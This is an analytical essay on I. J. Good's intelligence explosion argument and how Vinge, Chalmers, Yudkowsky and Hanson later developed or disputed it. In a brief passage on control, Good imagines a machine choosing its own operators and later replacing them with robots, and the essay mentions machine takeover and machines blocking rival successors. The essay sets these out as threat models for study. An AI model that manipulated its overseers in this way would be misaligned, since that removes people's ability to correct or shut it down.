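# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument and its later development

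## Good's argument of 1965

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, in a single paragraph of a long paper about the brain. The novelist Vernor Vinge, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have since developed their own versions. All of them share Good's premise that a gain in intelligence makes a further gain possible, and that the further gain is large enough to keep the process going. Most of the dispute about the intelligence explosion concerns that premise.

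The process behind the explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successor and the improved system does the next round of improving. This can happen without an explosion, for example if a machine improved itself steadily for decades. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an explosion may follow if the pace of self-improvement increases once a system has reached some critical level of ability.

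Good (1916–2009) earned his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941. There he was the main statistician under Alan Turing, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, and later helped design a version of Colossus, an early electronic computer. In 1958 IBM hired him for a few weeks to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, reports that Good traced the 1965 paper to his interest in such networks.

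### The argument in steps

In 1965 Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He drew the rest from the definition in two more sentences, and the whole passage comes apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
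2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and therefore a better one than itself, since humans designed it.
4. The better machine could design a better one again, and so on. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it is docile.

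Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the words "since humans designed it" to Good's argument. The third step needs them, because a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to improve on its own design. If humans designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design, and a better designer can improve on that. This reasoning covers only the first round, because machines design all the later ones. The fourth step therefore depends on a general rule that more intelligent machines are also better at designing intelligence. Chalmers made a rule of this kind an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis, whereas Good wrote "unquestionably" and gave no further defense of the step.

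*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument against the third step. It considers idealised machines that know mathematical truths and ranks them by ordinals, numbers that extend counting past the infinite. A machine that knows another machine's code, and knows that the other is mathematically truthful, must rank above it. A designer would presumably know both things about its own creation, so the creation would always rank lower. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain of such designs would eventually end. The paper allows one exception, for designers that collaborate. There seems to be a broader exception, because engineers who train a neural network do not know that everything it concludes is true, and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a trained network.

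Another weakness is that the argument starts from a machine that, by Good's definition, already far surpasses human intelligence. Much of the difficulty is in getting to such a machine from one about as able as a person, and the five steps do not cover this. Good addressed that transition separately, with an economic argument.

### The price of ultraintelligence

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

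Good gave no calculation for the factor of two, though much depends on it. If he was right, machine intelligence can continue past the human level at little extra cost, and anyone who can afford a machine as capable as a clerk can nearly afford one more intelligent than Einstein. If the cost instead rises steeply with intelligence, Bowden's objection has some force, and no one may ever buy the machine that is supposed to start the chain.

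Good then estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine in units of John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world C. F. Carter had put at 100,000 million pounds or more in a paper on economic growth. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10^17 pounds. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes (100 million pounds) to build it. On these figures the machine would be worth a billion times the outlay, so even a minute chance of success would seem to justify the spending. However, Good also said it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. If the value were negative, the loss would also be a billion times the outlay.

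### What the steps leave unstated

The argument moves from what a machine *could* do in the third step to what *would* happen in the fourth. This requires each machine in turn to do what it is capable of, a condition Chalmers makes explicit. A machine might lack the motivation, a war might intervene, or people might decide to stop it.

Good considered one case of a machine that lacks the motivation to design a better one, taken from a science fiction story in which the machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition. This answer addresses a machine whose only objection is losing its job, but not one that has no wish to be more intelligent, or one that would regard such a changed version of itself as a different machine.

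Good also did not state how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20 percent more intelligent than itself, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, as the argument requires, but intelligence levels off about 46 percent above the first machine's. Nor did Good state how long each design would take. If every design took twice as long as the last, intelligence might rise without limit but slowly.

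Good had said more about timing a few years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the printed version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He already described the "explosion" there, along with the loop that produces it, in which people build a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and use it to design a better one. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

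The phrase "critical size" was not new. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann used it for the point above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves, in a process that could become explosive. Von Neumann's threshold concerned complexity, whereas Good's concerned usefulness, and Good turned out to be wrong about usefulness. Barrat lists speech recognition, handwriting recognition and credit approval among the jobs that neural networks came to do, and those networks were far below human ability in general. Commercial use therefore brought about the long transition that Good hoped to engineer, at least below human level, but his reasoning gives little guide to the speed of progress beyond it.

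Building the machines that an intelligent machine designs would take components and power. In 1965 Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, but he did not ask who would pay for the second machine or the third. Vinding (2020) argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the feedback loop between machines and their makers is already familiar, since firms such as Intel employ people and computers together to make better technology. He argues that overcoming further bottlenecks in hardware and energy would require advancing the whole economy, so he asks whether the economy can explode. He grants that its growth rate has jumped in the past but finds recent trends discouraging. His objection is fair if every step needs new factories, but weaker if better software could bring large gains on existing computers, a possibility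 that Good did not examine.

The example of Intel raises a further problem. Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", but single people do not design computers. Good knew this, and wrote that the machine would not be on the drawing board until many people had talked big and others had built small. To outdo its makers, a machine has to outdo an organisation with its tools, suppliers and accumulated methods. It could far surpass every engineer at Intel and still be a poorer designer than the company as a whole. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts.

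Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, finds similar objections in earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson and J. Storrs Hall. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a quantitative version that he attributes roughly to Hanson. On this view, no single agent can contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-equivalent AI does not change this.

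In 1959 Good expected a great many machines, whereas the objection supposes a single agent. People can copy software but not engineers. A thousand ultraintelligent machines working together would also be an organisation, and how they compared with Intel would depend largely on how many copies their owners could afford to run. The objection therefore seems to move Good's threshold rather than remove it, from the first machine that beats a person to the first group of machines that beats an industry.

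### The neural network and the date

In the 1959 lecture, Good described two approaches to machine intelligence: imitating the physiology of the brain, and programming a computer to carry out particular intelligent activities. He observed that most researchers had taken the second. By 1965 he mainly favored the first. He assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a very large artificial neural network that used an ordinary computer for the more formal operations. The network would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, because he thought nothing else could compete with the brain at recall.

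The machine would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Good proposed that each artificial synapse have one of a fixed set of strengths. Successful use would give it a small chance of moving up a step, and long disuse a small chance of moving down. He believed that a network trained this way might pick up the meanings of words without anyone first solving all the problems of semantics. For the wiring, he suggested microminiature radio transmitters and receivers, with finer tuning for stronger connections.

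Much of this held up. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware. They learn language from examples, without a theory of meaning from their designers, and reinforcement is part of their training. They do not use the radio links, and engineers now set connection strengths by gradient descent, which calculates small adjustments that reduce the network's errors, instead of choosing each adjustment at random.

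Good called it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, but none did. In a 1959 lecture he had guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The missed date does not refute the argument, because none of its five steps contains a date. It does count against Good's judgment of how hard the machine would be to build, and his guess about double the cost relied on the same judgment.

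### The docile machine

Later writers often omit the condition in the fifth step. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotation just before these words, while Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, keeps them. The omission doesn't affect the case for an explosion, since the condition bears only on whether people can stop inventing afterwards, but it hides Good's concern about control. The condition is also strange, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust its advice before they had any independent means of controlling it.

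Good had raised the problem in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he returned to the dangers and proposed an association to deal with them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he also explained why being ready to switch off the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

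The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." In 1998, when Good received the Computer Pioneer Award of the IEEE Computer Society, he submitted a short third-person autobiography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat. In it Good said he had written the opening sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would keep them from preventing a takeover by the machines.

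## Vinge's singularity and Chalmers's premises

Vinge had already argued in 1993 that competition would keep people from stopping the machines, as Good came to fear late in life. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge claimed that if machines can surpass human intelligence, they will. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else develops it first. He took the mechanism from Good, who he thought had "captured the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

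Good had only a machine in mind, whereas Vinge described four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might reach it by themselves, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes gave Vinge a further reason for confidence that one would succeed. All but the biological route depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Extrapolating that trend, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

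### The opaque wall

Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. He reported that science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This claim concerns what people can foresee, while Good's mechanism concerns how machines improve, and either could hold without the other. If biologists raised human intelligence far above its present level but could raise it no further, the future might become unforeseeable without an intelligence explosion. Machines could also design better machines for many generations while people still predicted roughly what they would do, perhaps because the machines kept the goals their makers gave them. Vinge does not separate the two claims in his essay. He calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity at one point and the intellectual runaway its essence at another.

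Vinge supported the claim about foresight mainly by analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected a similar gap between machines and people. He did not think speed alone would be enough. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that only runs faster, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. His claim therefore depends on "strong superhumanity", which he admitted was hard to describe.

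Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collected comments on the idea from thirteen people. During the debate, Vinge reduced his position to two milder claims in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998): superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to that wording. Vinge did not mention machines improving machines in either claim, so the case for an explosion needs a separate argument.

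Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the essay with comments from 2003. They included what he considered the strongest argument against his view, that engineers might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organize it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in what they can do. He still thought his predicted dates were reasonable.

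### The speed explosion

Another argument for a runaway relies on speed alone. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of their machines every two years, and that machines as able as people then take over the design work. Because these machines run on the hardware they design, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The intervals are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and their sum approaches four years. The tenth doubling would come about a day and a half before the four-year mark.

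Yudkowsky posted this argument to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Hanson had suggested there that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to do it. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive Moore's law, with computers doubling their own speed, could outpace any task, however fast its difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument.

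Hanson's second point matters most because the sum is finite only if the work per doubling grows slowly enough. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, the sum rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling still takes two years and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

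An earlier version has explicit equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a community of computer scientists, human and artificial, whose size *c* starts at 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys, *x*, also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine scientists:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Spending adds machine scientists, and computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Together these give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and the squared term makes the community's size, *c*, infinite at a finite date for any positive *R*. The wait is less than five years if *R* is 1, about 11 if it is 0.1, and a little over 21 if it is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold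 makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He singled out the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. Their fall so far had required new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he wrote that the expectation of further inventions rested only on a faith based on past performance.

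### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers noted that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, and he used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion alone. He wanted to state the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows, with every line qualified by the words "absent defeaters":

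1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers called these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are more cautious figures than the enthusiasts'. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

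A defeater is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue. Chalmers chose this definition because counting anything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater would make the conclusion nearly trivial. An opponent can therefore refute the argument by showing that the capacity itself runs out. Chalmers conceded that resource shortages are a borderline case, but he mostly counted them as defeaters. Counting them this way weakens the conclusion considerably. If machines could design better successors but lacked the computing power to build them, there would be no superintelligence, and the argument would still be sound.

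Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behavior, since machines that behave superintelligently would transform the world either way. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that any beings who ask about it must live where it did evolve.

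The extension premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use an extendible method, one they can easily improve, AI+ should follow. Chalmers thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all probably qualify. Brain emulation does not clearly qualify, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Emulation is his main support for the equivalence premise, but it does little to support the extension premise. He replied that emulated brains could run faster or in large groups, and so help find an extendible method. The difficulty matters less if machine learning reaches human level before emulation does.

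### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an induction to support the amplification premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is defined as one created by AIₙ and at least δ more intelligent than its creator.

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
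3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

The starting point is true by definition. The final step holds if δ is a ratio and superintelligence is a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for which Chalmers suggested a hundred. The step from each system to the next depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₀ was able to build AI₁. If AI₁ is better than AI₀ by a factor δ, the thesis implies that the best machine AI₁ can build is better than the best AI₀ could build by at least the same factor. AI₁ can therefore build an AI₂, and the reasoning repeats.

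Chalmers acknowledged that the thesis might fail because gains in intelligence shrink, for example if a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent and then 2.5 percent. The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level under this pattern and three others.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 107 | none |
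| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.55 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If every generation gains 10 percent, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10 percent and halves each generation, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the start. Even if each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence less than triples. In the third row, the gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number. Intelligence then grows without limit, but it takes more than 10^19 generations to increase a hundredfold.

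Chalmers pointed out that the thesis does not have to hold forever. With constant gains of 10 percent, it needs to hold for 49 generations, and only among some class of machines that people can start. If each generation took a year, the process would take about half a century, which roughly fits his time frame of decades. He expected it to take less time because the machines would run on faster hardware.

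### Scales of intelligence

All these percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers observed that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled one. Suppose a second scale gives each machine one plus the natural logarithm of its score on the first. The same machines that went from 1 to 107 on the first scale go from 1 to only 5.7 on the second, with shrinking percentage gains. Someone could also stretch the scale so that the series that stopped at 1.21 shows gains of 10 percent forever. Chalmers's answer was to allow only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgments of intelligence. This rules out the most contrived scales, but people have little intuitive sense of what 10 percent more intelligence would be.

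Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It assumes a self-amplifying capacity *G*, such as programming ability. This means that people can create systems with more *G* than they have, and that among the systems descended from these, an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the highest *G* a system can create. It also assumes that a large enough increase in *G* will always raise some other capacity *H* that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. *G* then explodes by the same induction, and *H* rises with it. If a hundredfold increase in *H* required a thousandfold increase in *G*, it would take 73 generations with *G* growing 10 percent in each.

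This version still compares ratios, so the choice of scale still matters. But some particular capacities have natural units, such as the time a program takes to finish a task, so researchers could measure whether gains in them are proportionate.

### What might prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorted the ways the argument could fail into three groups. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. This may happen because people are near the upper limit of intelligence, because they cannot build anything above their own level, or because returns diminish. Correlation obstacles arise if a capacity does explode but other abilities improve little with it, so that machines become superb programmers but remain poor at science or diplomacy. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which he divided into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational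 ones.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that gains of 10 percent would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to larger gains in the next generation. Even among humans, he wrote, a relatively small difference in ability can separate Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The example is weak support for the thesis, which concerns how good the product is at designing, because a computer of Turing's day was not a better designer than Turing. Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person lacked. Chalmers also replied that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

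Most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but Chalmers expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacles. People might choose not to build AI+, or might forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor, either because its designers made it unwilling or because it saw that a successor was not in its interest. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but if others already existed, they might block it.

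Vinge would have expected competition to defeat any ban. When Chalmers raised the question at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. But this argument mainly concerns human decisions, and gives less reason to expect a machine to build its own replacement.

### The replies of 2012

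In 2012 Chalmers replied to the 26 contributions to a symposium on his article. By his account, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to object that a machine limited to what a Turing machine (the standard model of a computer) can compute can never create one that exceeds this limit, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that AI++ need not exceed the limit. If humans are within it, then so are both mice and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of the range of intelligence possible within it. Bringsjord also held that humans exceed the limit. Chalmers answered that nature must then contain processes that exceed it, and engineers might build them into a machine. The point about mice and Einstein seems enough to defeat the main objection.

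Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture also develops, so he saw no need for a special argument to expect superintelligence. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. He added that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up needed to close that gap. This is a little unfair, because Hanson had pointed to earlier jumps in growth when farming and industry arrived. Hanson's complaint also has some force against Chalmers's time frames. They make the premises easier to accept, but they allow intelligence to rise over many decades, which few people would call an explosion.

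The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the most relevant objection, calling the argument unsound because a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since each AIₙ₊₁ must be at least δ more intelligent than its creator. This defends only the argument's validity, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. A sound argument also needs true premises. If the gains shrink as McDermott described, at some point there is no AIₙ₊₁, so the premise that each system leads to the next is false and the argument is unsound.

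McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. In support of the key premise, Chalmers replied that more intelligent systems would find new methods and would not have to extend one method all the way. He also referred to his earlier reply on diminishing returns. However, he acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and wrote that the success of his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He noted with mild disappointment that none of the commentators had focused on that thesis.

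Chalmers's fallback argument relied on speed and numbers. He argued that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond humans, even if its methods of thought were no better. This may be true, but it changes the claim, because in 2010 he had stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Vinge called this kind of advantage weak superhumanity.

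A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers a parallel that tests the thesis. If people trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better ones, since teaching teachers is a part of teaching. By Good's reasoning there would then be a teaching explosion, but nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain may make returns diminish. AI designers can give a machine more memory or a new architecture, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. That removes one cause of diminishing returns, but designers may still find each improvement harder than the last.

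## Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the speed of improvement

Chalmers left open how much each generation of machines would gain and how long it would take. Yudkowsky made these the main questions in 2013, referring readers to Chalmers for replies to the claim that an explosion is impossible. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much further ability comes from using cognitive work to improve cognition. He set aside whether a machine would want to improve and whether governments would let it, reasoning that nobody needs a policy to slow self-improvement if it is slow even at its fastest.

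### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Yudkowsky wanted a simple process in which a small change in one number, here *k*, completely changes the outcome. He wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

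If *k* is 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the total levels off at 1,000. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations. In a nuclear explosion *k* may be about 2.3, and the number doubles in less than one generation.

The length of a generation also matters. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. Their delay stretched the doubling time to two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had been enough to produce the same *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore called a self-improving AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

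### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky matched three views of AI to these ranges of *k*. He called the case where *k* is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, and researchers soon run out of easy discoveries. An AI that does *w* units of work on improving itself might then gain only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting that return raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of von Neumann would accomplish little more than one, and people would remain cheaper than machines for most skilled work.

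If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. People who expect this outcome see no reason why minds made of silicon should change the pattern. They expect any single AI to matter little compared with billions of people, so they think growth would speed up gradually as AI became cheaper and did more of the work.

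Yudkowsky defended the "intelligence explosion", with prompt *k* well above 1. People have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself by rewriting its software or renting more computers. In his scenario, the AI soon learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and no explosion followed. This shows that a specialized program can reach one of the scenario's milestones without being able to improve itself. It doesn't refute the scenario, since designing molecular factories is much harder.

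Yudkowsky also lowered Good's starting point, because a machine that is good at building AI could start the process even if it were poor at other tasks, such as charming people. He suggested the AI equivalent of von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, as a practical upper limit for this threshold. His reasoning was that if such a machine could not build something better than itself, people could not either. He guessed that the real threshold was well below this. A lower threshold partly answers the objection that Good's argument skips the hardest stage, although people would still have to reach that threshold by themselves.

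### Evidence from brains and chess

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the dates he uses, the later step took about 1.8 million years and the earlier one 3.2 million. An obvious objection is that natural selection may have come to favor intelligence more strongly over time, which could have shortened the later step even if its improvements were harder.

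Yudkowsky accepted that it probably had, but argued that steeply falling returns were still unlikely. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. With a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is about 875 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller benefits, most would never have spread.

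Brain size somewhat supports the same conclusion. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If a better neural design had made additional brain tissue less useful, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. The brain grew instead, so better design apparently made a larger brain more worthwhile. It also grew only fourfold, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But the comparison is weak evidence about the returns from size alone, because Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between people and chimpanzees to better design.

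Much of the human advantage may also come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across people and generations. A species gains this ability only once, so an AI might have no comparable gain ahead of it. Yudkowsky doubted that people had already crossed every such threshold, since they cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another or rewrite their own neural code. His point is reasonable, but the fossil record provides no evidence about thresholds above the human level. It can count against steeply falling returns below that level, but it can't show how much a machine would gain from redesigning itself, because evolved brains did not design the brains that came after them.

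In computer chess, where improvement has been measured, each doubling of the computing power given to a fixed program adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This looks like the fizzle partly because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to lost by ten. If strength were measured by that ratio instead, each doubling of computing power would multiply it by a roughly constant factor.

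Better programs also made a large difference. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about 500 points more with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that improvements in software can outweigh improvements in hardware. However, people wrote the better programs. Deep Rybka could not use its strength at chess to write its successor, so the figures show that there was room to improve but are not evidence about *k*.

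### The argument from complexity

The argument that self-improvement would fizzle out often rests on the difficulty of searching very large spaces of possibilities. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes a version of this argument from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day become a barrier to AI research, and that human intelligence may face the same barrier. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than humans, are not superintelligent. These animals do show that brain size is not enough, but Yudkowsky would agree, since he expected most gains to come from better design.

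Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can seem to give the argument a mathematical basis. *The New York Times* (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI's AI had refuted one of the field's central assumptions in October 2026. This assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a machine-checked proof accompanied the result and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open.

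Neither fact establishes what the returns to AI research will be. Results of this kind mostly concern exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem, while an AI researcher needs only a method that works better on the cases that arise in practice. Programmers, for example, made chess programs far stronger without solving chess. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also does not show how many useful improvements to AI remain, or how hard they will be to find.

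### Hanson's case for shared growth

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about the speed of improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another and plans to keep its improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

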